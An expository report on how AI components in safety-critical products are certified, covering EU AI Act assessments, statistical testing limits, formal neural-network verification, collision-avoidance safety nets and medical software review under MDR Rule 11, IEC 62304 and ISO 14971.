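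*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that the Act's accuracy requirement relies on harmonised standards and on benchmarks that are still to be developed. Task-specific reports are under way for computer vision and for language. The paper adds that evaluating performance involves normative as well as technical choices. One version of the vest might inflate in 99% of falls but also go off by mistake once a year, while another inflates in 95% of falls and goes off by mistake once in twenty years. A vest that inflates by mistake in heavy traffic can cause a crash. An engineer can measure both rates, but choosing between the vests means deciding how many injuries of one kind to accept in order to prevent injuries of another.

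In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) broke the legal requirements into smaller ones and matched these with verification activities from standards and recognised practice. They did this because there were few concrete mappings of this kind. If every notified body used the same list of checks, their assessments would be more consistent, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

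*Governance-as-Code* (2026) wrote 43 criteria for generative AI that a computer can check. On two test systems, the software reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The authors had to turn the Act's open wording into explicit numbers, and they admit that a "failure" in their results means a gap relative to their own reading of the law. So a method can appear fairly quickly once somebody sets the numbers. Researchers can propose them, but have no authority to make a manufacturer or a notified body accept them.

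### A method that nobody requires

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), a position paper, disputes that the method is missing. Thomas Doms worked within the industry, for the certifier TÜV Austria. The paper criticises the draft AI Act for requiring a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality, and warns that such an assessment creates a "false illusion of trust". It argues that machine-learning researchers have known for decades how to test a trained model, and that the law should have made those tests the core of the assessment.

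Nessler and colleagues' procedure begins with a description of the application precise enough for an independent engineer to draw random cases from it. For an X-ray program, that includes the type of machine and how technicians position patients. The developers then derive minimum performance figures from the risk analysis. Conventional engineering usually takes the likelihood of a hazard as given, but here it becomes a target the model has to meet. Finally, someone tests the model on fresh random cases that have not influenced its training, even indirectly through what the engineers know. For this reason, Nessler and colleagues reject an official, fixed test set for certification. Once certificates depended on it, information about its contents would leak into training, and the scores would lose their meaning.

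This is feasible for some products. A group of hospitals could supply a random selection of the brain scans they take next month. But nobody can draw a random sample of next year's motorcycle crashes, and a staged fall with a dummy or a stunt rider differs from a real crash. Nessler and colleagues accept that large samples may take a lot of effort, and they allow synthetic cases or extra sampling of critical situations if a mathematical argument supports it. For the vest, it would be hard to show that staged falls resemble real ones. The objection that no method exists is therefore much stronger for products that must work in rare emergencies than for those that do a routine task thousands of times a day.

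*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) supports "not yet" more than "cannot". It acknowledges that mature, shared methods are still emerging, but argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can give assessors stable evidence even when the models and data remain uncertain.

The complaint about paperwork could also be made about aircraft software. Its certifiers rely heavily on documents too, but they can point to decades of flying with few serious failures. Learned components have no comparable record yet. A developer may keep excellent notes on where the training data came from, but certifiers have little experience from which to judge how much safer this makes the product.

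A certificate can also cover the wrong thing. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assessed a facial emotion recognition system using a catalogue of checks from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, but cautions that this was not the assessment the AI Act requires. It gives the same warning about certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because they cover an organisation's management, not the individual product. A buyer who sees such a certificate in a brochure could easily think the product itself had been assessed.

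### Who pays the assessor

An older criticism applies to certifiers of every kind of product. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have objected to the AI Act entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. Manufacturers choose and pay their assessor, so a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. The lack of a pass mark makes this worse. An assessor who wants to please a client can interpret "appropriate" accuracy generously, and bad faith would be hard to prove, whereas an assessor checking a fixed distance between a guard and a blade would have to falsify a measurement.

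The best-known failure in medical devices involved breast implants rather than AI. In 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse was filling its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited the company's quality system for more than a decade. The company had hidden the evidence before announced visits, so the case shows more about how a determined manufacturer can deceive an auditor than about the effect of fees. Device law now requires unannounced audits.

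Defenders point to the legal rules on independence and pay, and to the accreditors who check notified bodies. A national accreditation body is a non-profit public authority with no competitor in its own country, so certifiers cannot shop around for a more lenient accreditor. Public reviewers such as the FDA also collect fees from manufacturers, though a company the FDA turns down generally cannot take its application to a rival agency. These safeguards probably prevent crude favouritism. They do less to stop certifiers from giving regular customers the benefit of the doubt, which is easiest when the criteria are vague.

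The EU has tried a different arrangement for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as those on very large online platforms. The European Parliament and Council made the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessments these systems need. The Commission appoints a notified body to do the work and can dismiss it immediately. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it. The arrangement was not designed for AI in lifts, vests or medical devices, whose manufacturers still choose their own assessors.

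### Where the two sides part

Certifiers and their critics agree that nobody can check a network by reading its weights, but they disagree about what tests can show. Certifiers accept a measured error rate as evidence that a network is fit for a stated use, but critics doubt that the rate holds for conditions or rare events that the test did not sample. If tests alone cannot settle that doubt, the remaining question is whether a mathematical proof about the network can help.

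The two sides also disagree about the quality of reviews. Certifiers point to their experience and to the faults they find in manufacturers' files. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal verification methods, cites analyses that found audits of AI systems significantly inconsistent and limited in technical depth. Those analyses cover AI audits in general, so the records of approved products are better evidence about reviews by notified bodies and the FDA.

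It is also unclear whether standards will give pass criteria. A standard might set a maximum error rate for a particular task, or it might only require the manufacturer to choose a rate and justify it. In the second case, two notified bodies could follow the same standard and reach opposite decisions about the same network.

Certifiers want to add AI specialists to their existing teams. This could work well at a large company such as BSI but badly at a small body that assesses two or three products with machine-learned components a year. Buscemi and colleagues already describe readiness as uneven across the member states.

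The last disagreement is about whether a certificate remains valid after the model is updated. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) calls conformity assessments "document-based and episodic", while many developers want to retrain their models continually. A company that retrains every month needs either twelve assessments a year or advance approval for models that do not exist yet.

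## What testing and formal proof can show about a neural network

If a network passes every test, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail, though it could still fail. This calculation explains much of the disagreement between certifiers and their critics. A company can easily run enough tests to support a modest claim, but confirming the failure rates that regulators expect of aircraft would take more tests than anyone could finish.

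### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a network fails with probability p on every trial, and no trial influences another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

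To show that a network fails less than once in 10,000 trials, engineers therefore need 3/0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. A camera that inspects one part per second on a production line completes that many in a little over eight hours. For functions whose failure could kill someone, engineers usually set the target per hour of operation. Confirming a target of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, takes about 300 million failure-free hours by the same rule. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to accumulate that many hours.

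Good networks often fail such a test too. A network that fails once in 20,000 trials has half the failure rate that the first target allows, yet it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the test allows one failure, engineers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

### The same score in a large group and a small one

Most diagnostic programs make some mistakes in testing, so an assessor needs a range of plausible detection rates. Suppose a program finds 190 of 200 tumours, or 95%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. If 20 of those tumours were in patients under 40 and the program found 19 of them, the detection rate for that group is also 95%, but the interval is about 76% to 99%. The test therefore cannot rule out that the program misses nearly a quarter of tumours in younger patients.

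To make the interval for younger patients as narrow as the overall one, the manufacturer needs 200 tumours from that group. If younger patients account for a tenth of all tumours, it needs about 2,000 tumours in total. If one scan in ten shows a tumour, it needs about 20,000 scans, each with a reliable diagnosis to compare against.

Small groups can also make a sound program look bad. If the true detection rate is 95% in every group and a manufacturer reports ten groups of 20 tumours each, there is a 54% chance that the program finds 17 or fewer in at least one group. An assessor who demands an explanation for every weak subgroup will often be asking about a result that arose by chance.

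### When the arithmetic stops applying

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Video frames are far from independent, because successive frames of the same person are nearly the same picture. At 30 frames a second, a car records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, and in that time it may pass 25 pedestrians. If the network recognises all 25 throughout, counting each pedestrian as one independent trial gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 11%, whereas counting each frame would give 1 in 10,000.

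Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a similar problem for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety analysis allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If the images were independent, a network that misses the sign in one image in ten would miss about 5 signs in 100,000 operations, about a quarter of the permitted rate. But low sun behind a sign can spoil all 12 images. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and assumes independence only to set the requirement. To verify the finished system, engineers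 must use data that keep the correlation.

Pai also calculates how many independent images the engineers need to estimate the network's error rate. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger gap. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the engineers need 26,393 images, even though the network may miss one image in ten. Halving ε quadruples the number of images needed. As Pai points out, the formula is pessimistic, and methods that assume more about the data need fewer images.

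Test cases must also resemble the cases the product will meet. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night. If 95% of the test images show daytime scenes, the measured miss rate is about one in 500. A taxi company whose cars encounter half their pedestrians at night will see a rate of about one in 95. A larger test set with the same share of night scenes would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Conditions can also change after the test, so Pai ties the failure rate to a period in which the mix of inputs stays stable.

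Finally, the developers must not have used the test set to choose the model. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, and tests them all on the same 30,000 cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the versions fail on different cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company can then submit that version with a genuine record of 30,000 clean trials, although it is no better than the other 19. An assessor who sees only the final report cannot detect this. The remedy is to test the submitted version on fresh cases, as Nessler and colleagues proposed, or to keep a record of every earlier use of the test set.

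### What a formal proof covers

A test checks a neural network on one input, whereas formal verification can prove that the network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). A verification tool may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in the region that violates it), or run out of time and return no answer.

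Many tools calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool carries these ranges through every layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the network classifies every input in the region as a pedestrian.

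Simple ranges quickly become too wide, because they ignore how quantities depend on one another. If a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always zero, but calculating with ranges gives −1 to 1. Tools therefore use tighter bounds and split hard problems into cases, such as one where a particular unit is on and one where it is off. Splitting on 30 units can produce a billion cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trade-off between methods that always reach an answer but can take exponentially long and faster methods that often fail to prove properties that are true.

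Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one, for example by at most two of 255 brightness steps in each pixel. Such a proof is useful evidence that the network resists the small, deliberate alterations that the certifiers' groups warned about. It also covers some ordinary sensor noise.

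But stability is a much weaker property than recognising pedestrians, since a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly stable. Even a proof that starts from a correctly recognised photograph covers only tiny changes to its pixels. If the pedestrian moves one pace to the left, many pixels change by far more than two brightness steps, and the proof no longer applies. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) states that formal methods give no meaningful information about changes larger than the certified ones.

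To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, and no such description exists. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) reports that researchers can verify object detectors only for local robustness. The main obstacle is therefore the missing specification, which faster computers would not provide.

Networks with a few meaningful inputs are easier to specify. The maker of the motorcyclist's airbag vest could state a range of sensor readings for normal riding and try to prove that the vest never inflates while the readings stay in that range. Proving that the vest inflates in every fall would require describing all the readings that falls can produce, which is the same problem as with the pedestrian.

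### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks with up to 138 million parameters. The table gives the winning tool's results on four of the benchmarks, counting each pair of network and property as one problem.

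| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These results contradict Levy and Perl's April 2026 claim that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. But the size of the network is only part of the difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary, and a proof about one pixel is very weak evidence of how the network will behave on a road. The tool found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 traffic sign problems, although two of the three networks correctly classified over 95% of their ordinary German test images.

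The benchmark closest to the pedestrian detector used a version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. The winning tool proved 66 of 72 properties, each stating that the detector still finds an object after small changes to the image. To make the proofs feasible, the benchmark used a much smaller network in place of the main part of the detector, and images only 52 pixels square.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One benchmark used networks trained for provable stability on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The best network for changes of two brightness steps classified 84% of test images correctly, but a verification tool could prove only 66% both correct and stable. For changes of eight steps, the best network classified 57% correctly, and the tool could prove 35% both correct and stable. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same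 photographs. A manufacturer who chose a provable network would therefore gain protection against small disturbances, but the network would miss many more objects in normal use.

An assessor must also trust the tool that produced the proof. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winning tool and 94 for the tool in fourth place, though some of the 94 may be cases where the tool found a counterexample but failed to supply it properly. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool that finished tenth reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The winner's developers had proposed this benchmark and left out images for which they could find counterexamples, so the results may not show whether the extra proofs were sound. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs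 that a separate program can check. Such proofs would suit certifiers well, because they would need to trust only the checker.

New tools are becoming easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to build the second-placed tool in about two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

For camera systems, some researchers join the network being examined to a second one that generates images. In one benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image of the taxiway. The combined network has only these four inputs, and the best tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs concern behaviour on a taxiway, which is much closer to what an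 assessor wants to know. But they apply only to images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real taxiways look sufficiently like them.

### A statistical certificate for stability

Levy and Perl propose a certification test that estimates a network's stability instead of proving it, so that the test can scale. Its first part, called RoMA, measures how stable a network is around one input. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies, each differing from the original by no more than a stated amount. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often a random disturbance would raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer above a chosen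 threshold.

The second part, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly selected, correctly classified images from one category, such as images with pedestrians. It averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. The network passes if the upper bound is no higher than the acceptable failure rate. The public authority that sets this rate would also decide which disturbances count.

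RoMA is practical for a certifier because the tester only has to run the network and read its confidence scores, so the manufacturer can keep the weights secret. Another laboratory can repeat the test and may get a result that invalidates the certificate. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

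The certificate gives a limit, at a stated confidence level, on how often random disturbances of the stated kind change a correct answer. It doesn't count pedestrians the network missed before any disturbance. If a detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians and the disturbances never change those 95 detections, the other five don't affect the result. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl add that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can be certified.

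RoMA can estimate very low failure rates from a limited sample only by extrapolating. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations from the mean. A thousand samples can show whether the scores fit the curve out to roughly three standard deviations, and beyond that the tester is assuming that the fit continues. Agreement to within 1% is too coarse to confirm probabilities this small.

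Levy and Perl apply the method to automatic emergency braking, with a target of one failure in a billion hours. They consider glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, but present the case as a proof of concept and report no measurements. They say developers can calculate the necessary sample size beforehand, but they don't give it. For a rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula Pai uses gives about 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> images. At a million images per second, the test would take more than 80,000 years. The target is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a rate per disturbed image. Levy and Perl would convert one to the other with weights for how often each disturbance occurs, but their example gives almost none of these weights.

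The method is practical for less demanding failure rates. gRoMA needs about 26,500 images to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. A certifier could use it to compare two versions of a detector or to check whether one is unusually sensitive to glare. It cannot show that a detector meets the failure rates aviation regulators require for the most critical functions.

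### A network checked on every input

The best case for certification comes from a network with very few inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, August 2026) studies simplified versions of ACAS X, a new generation of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them how to avoid it. ACAS X looks up the best advice for each situation in an enormous table. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore train neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

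Christensen and colleagues divide the horizontal system, which advises pilots to turn left or right, among 40 small networks. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. The 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings give 53,792 possible input combinations per network. The vertical system uses nine networks with 4,053,465 possible combinations each. A computer can run every network on all of its possible inputs and compare the advice with the original table.

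The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of inputs in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The researchers stored the correct advice for the remaining inputs in a small lookup table, which they call a safety net. In flight, the system would check this table first and use the network only if it found no entry. The combination therefore matches the original table on every listed input, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a larger lookup table. The vertical system's roughly 800,000 corrections take up over 99% of its memory, but the whole system still fits in 223 mebibytes. The horizontal system needs less than five mebibytes.

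The developers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally invalidate the result, but it does no harm here because the test included every input the networks will ever have to handle.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper proposing objectives for machine learning in aircraft. One objective asks applicants for numerical bounds on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that statistical theory often gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues say that in their system this gap is exactly zero on the listed inputs. They match their method to eleven of the objectives, including those on stability, robustness and verification against requirements. EASA proposed a new version of the paper in June 2026, and they believe their argument still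 applies. The researchers did the matching themselves, and EASA has not approved a product on this basis.

The guarantee has limits even in this favourable case. Real aircraft move continuously, so the system has to round each measurement to the nearest listed value, and the exhaustive check does not show that this rounding is safe. The listed bearings, for example, are nine degrees apart. The check also shows only that the system agrees with the original table, so any bad advice in that table remains. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances would require about 1.2 billion inputs in place of each set of 53,792.

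The method does not extend to camera images, first because there are too many of them. Even an image of eight by eight pixels, each either black or white, has 2<sup>64</sup> possible versions, and a computer that checked a million per second would need more than 500,000 years. The more basic problem is that nobody has a table of correct answers for camera images. The collision-avoidance networks compress a function that engineers already know in full, so every mistake can be corrected from the lookup table. For a pedestrian detector, people would have to label every possible image, and the car could then look up the answer without using a network.

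### Ways to need less proof

Engineers can also design the product so that its safety depends less on the network. The sign detector that Pai studied alerts pilots, who remain the main safeguard and only need the alert if they are distracted. The safety analysis therefore rates a failure of the alert as minor and permits one failure per 1,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers could confirm that rate with 3,000 failure-free hours.

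A runtime monitor is a second system that checks the network during operation. The simplest kind checks whether each input lies in the range that the engineers tested, which takes a few lines of ordinary code for distances and bearings. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects when conditions are outside the certified range, for instance in extreme weather, and starts a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe state. Other monitors compare the network's output with the reading from a different sensor.

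A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a camera network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and a radar monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures. Together they fail dangerously once in 100 million hours, which is the 10<sup>-8</sup> target set at the start of this section. Engineers could confirm the camera network's failure rate with 30,000 failure-free hours and the radar's miss rate with 30,000 camera failures, all caught by the radar, instead of 300 million hours of driving.

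The saving depends on testing the radar on the kinds of failure that the camera will have in use. Heavy rain can blind the camera and weaken the radar at the same time, and if the test leaves out such days, the multiplication gives a far too optimistic number. A good network also rarely fails, so the engineers will have to induce most of the 30,000 camera failures artificially and then show that these resemble real ones. A monitor that judges from camera images whether a scene is unusual may itself be a neural network, which the assessor would also have to certify. False alarms can create a new danger by making the car stop suddenly on a motorway.

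Restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system may work, reduces the testing needed. Suppose engineers want to show a failure rate below 1% separately for every combination of five kinds of weather, four levels of light and five types of road. Each of the 100 combinations needs about 300 failure-free trials, for a total of about 30,000. If the manufacturer limits the product to daylight, two kinds of weather and two types of road, only four combinations remain, and about 1,200 trials are enough. Representative data is also easier to collect for a shuttle that follows one route than for a car that can go anywhere.

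The restriction helps only if the product stays within it. A shuttle that may run only by day and on dry roads needs a reliable way to detect when it must stop. A clock and a moisture sensor can detect most such cases, and an assessor can examine both by conventional methods. A network that classifies the weather from the camera image would need the same kind of evidence as the pedestrian detector.

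## How reviewers assess medical software that contains a trained model

The program from the earlier example, which looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, illustrates the steps of a review. Its neural network is frozen, and in the manufacturer's tests it again finds 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. The hospital's scanner sends every head scan to the program. If the network finds a likely bleed, the program moves that scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. The manufacturer applies first to a European notified body and then to the FDA.

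### How the stated purpose determines the risk class

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class of most medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs to class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the rule leaves virtually no medical software in class I, where manufacturers can generally certify their own products.

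A patient whose bleed goes unnoticed can die within hours, so on a literal reading the program belongs to class III. A table in the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) supports a lower class. The MDCG is a committee of member-state representatives, and its guidance is not legally binding. The table classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences what happens next. For a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is in class III, software that "drives" clinical management is in class IIb, and software that only informs it is in class IIa. The MDCG's examples of class III include software that diagnoses acute stroke from images so that doctors can choose a treatment.

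The table's categories come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which counts triage as driving clinical management. The program is therefore probably in class IIb if the manufacturer says it prioritises scans for review. The same network moves to class III if the manufacturer says it diagnoses bleeding in the brain. Class IIa would be hard to defend, because the IMDRF reserves "informing" for output that triggers no immediate or near-term action, and this program is meant to make a radiologist look at a scan sooner.

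The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 would write these categories into Rule 11. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk, but that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words". Under the proposed text, software for a critical situation with a risk of death is in class III, and software that drives clinical management in a critical situation is in class IIb. The bleeding program fits both descriptions, and the stricter class applies when two fit. The program could therefore move up to class III, even though the rule is meant to avoid unnecessarily high classes.

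In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging companies, objects to this overlap and warns that manufacturers could lower their software's class by describing it as informing doctors instead of driving their decisions. COCIR would make the class depend on whether a health professional oversees the output, which is easier to check than the difference between "inform" and "drive". The bleeding program would then fall to class IIa, because a radiologist reads every scan. But a radiologist who has learned to trust the program may read unflagged scans less carefully. COCIR's members would also benefit from the lower class. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The existing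 rule applies until a reform takes effect.

### What the notified body reads, and when it only takes samples

A device's risk class determines how much technical documentation a notified body reviews in addition to its quality audit. For class III, the notified body must examine each device's file before the device goes on sale. For most class IIb devices, it must examine only one representative file from each generic device group, meaning devices with a similar purpose or technology. For class IIa, one file from each broader category is enough. The body examines further files while the certificate is valid, and COCIR notes that the risk class also determines how often.

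If the manufacturer of the bleeding program also sells software that flags blocked arteries in the brain, the notified body may put the two in one group. It might then choose to review the file on blocked arteries, and hospitals could use the bleeding program for a year or more before any outside reviewer reads its test report. Reviewing a sample from each group is reasonable for similar syringes but riskier for neural networks, because two programs from the same company may have different training data, and a good test result for one is little evidence that the other works.

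Certificates currently last up to five years. The Commission's proposal would allow certificates without an expiry date, with periodic reviews whose extent depends on the device's risk, as Gleiss Lutz explains. Renewal lets a reviewer re-examine old evidence, so the effect of the change will depend on how thorough the periodic reviews are.

When the body does open the file, it finds the usual design and risk documents, the instructions for use, and the results of software verification and validation. For the quality audit, auditors return to the company at least once a year. They may pick one software release and follow it through the company's records. They can ask who approved it, which tests it had to pass, and what the company did when a hospital complained about a missed bleed.

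The manufacturer must also submit a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. First, the manufacturer has to show that the program's output has an accepted connection with the patient's condition. This is easy here, because doctors have long diagnosed bleeding from CT scans. Second, it has to demonstrate technical performance, which includes the figures of 95% and 10%. Third, it has to show that the output brings the promised benefit to the intended patients. If the claimed benefit is a faster diagnosis, a high detection rate does not prove it. In a hospital where radiologists already read every emergency scan within five minutes, reordering the list will save very little time.

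Manufacturers of class III devices generally have to conduct a clinical investigation, a study with patients, though COCIR mentions exceptions such as some modifications of a device already on the market. The choice of the word "prioritises" or "diagnoses" can thus determine whether an outsider reads the file before sale and whether the company must conduct a clinical investigation.

### The notified bodies' questions about AI

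Team-NB and IG-NB's questionnaire of November 2024 shows what reviewers look for in such a file. Its questions, about 190 in all, range from the developers' qualifications to the product's withdrawal from the market. The two associations present them as best practice but do not make them mandatory. The table gives the questions on the main points and the kind of answer that would satisfy reviewers.

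| Subject | What the manufacturer has to explain | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Which hospitals and devices supplied the scans, which scans it excluded, and why the rest represent the intended patients | A justification |
| Amount of data | How many records it used, overall and for patient subgroups | A justification |
| Labelling | Who labelled the scans, by what criteria, and how it checked their competence and their labels | A documented procedure, with reasons for the main choices |
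| Separation of test data | How it divided the data and kept test scans out of training | Complete separation, and a justification of the proportions |
| Results by subgroup | How the model performs for different features, as well as overall | Separate results, with no minimum for any group |
| Clinical validation | Whether the device achieves the expected benefit | Criteria that the manufacturer set in advance |
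| Monitoring after sale | When a change in performance requires action | Thresholds that the manufacturer sets |

None of the questions sets a threshold that every device must meet, but a few have only one good answer. It is a defect if test scans were also in the training data or if the manufacturer cannot reproduce its own results. The manufacturer must also rule out label leakage, where the input gives away the answer. For example, if most scans with confirmed bleeds come from a scanner in the surgical ward, and that scanner prints its name in a corner of the image, the network may learn to recognise the name instead of the blood.

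Other questions refer to a threshold but let the manufacturer choose it. One company might set a target detection rate of 90% and measure 91%, while another sets 95% and measures 94%. If the test sets are comparable, the second program is better, yet only the first meets its target. Team-NB and IG-NB limit this freedom by asking whether the targets correspond to the state of the art, including available benchmarks. A reviewer can therefore reject a target of 90% if competing programs reliably reach 95%, but has to know those programs to do so.

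For the remaining questions, the manufacturer only has to give reasons. It might write, "We used 400 scans because a similar published study did," and the reviewer has to decide whether that is a good reason. The calculations for small groups in the previous section can help. If only 20 of the 400 scans show bleeds in patients over 80, the reviewer can point out that the manufacturer knows very little about performance in that group. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask whether the manufacturer has checked that its confidence intervals are valid, but they do not say how narrow an interval should be.

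After each question, the associations list any provisions or standards that support it. They list none for five of the eight questions on labelling and six of the eleven on evaluating the model. The questions without listed support include those about the limits of safe operation and about why the manufacturer did not choose a simpler model. A manufacturer who answers one of these questions poorly has not broken any standard, so the reviewer would have to argue from the Regulation's general requirements on safety and performance.

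They are reluctant to certify self-learning devices because a manufacturer must validate software before selling it. Learning changes the program's performance, and a large enough change may require a new assessment before the altered device goes on the market. Team-NB and IG-NB report that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove conformity for such devices. The two groups do not rule out certifying products that stay within the validated range. For instance, the bleeding program might keep its weights fixed and use the radiologists' feedback to adjust only its alarm threshold, between two set values. As the threshold falls, the program finds more bleeds and raises more false alarms, so tests at the two values give limits on its performance at every setting in between, at least for patients like those tested. No comparably simple test covers a network that changes all its weights.

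The associations did not consider the AI Act's specific requirements in the questionnaire and announced a comprehensive revision. Team-NB's website still carried the first version in June 2026.

### What IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 cover

Team-NB and IG-NB refer most often to general standards for medical devices. Software reviewers rely heavily on two of these. IEC 62304 describes how to develop and maintain medical software, and ISO 14971 describes how to manage the risks of any medical device. The FDA recognises both, so a manufacturer can use much of the same documentation in Europe and the United States.

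IEC 62304 has three safety classes, which are separate from the risk classes in Rule 11. Software is in class A if a failure cannot cause injury, in class B if it can cause only minor injury, and in class C if it can cause serious injury or death. The bleeding program belongs in class C unless the manufacturer can show that other safeguards, such as the radiologist's own reading, keep any harm minor. For class C, the developers must write requirements, divide the software into units, design each unit in detail, and test the units separately and together. They must also control versions, investigate reported problems, and list every component whose development history they don't know, such as an open-source library that runs the network.

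The edition of the standard that Team-NB and IG-NB cite dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015, and has no requirements for training data, labels or error rates. A developer can treat the network as one unit and test it, but the standard also requires a design detailed enough for a programmer to implement each class C unit correctly. Developers can specify the number of layers and the training procedure in advance, but they cannot specify the weights until training has produced them. The training code never becomes part of the product, so on a narrow reading the standard does not cover it, even though a mistake there can ruin the model. To fill this gap, Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer keeps the model and the training code under version control.

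The standard also excludes the final validation of the device. Reviewers must therefore look for evidence of clinical accuracy elsewhere in the file.

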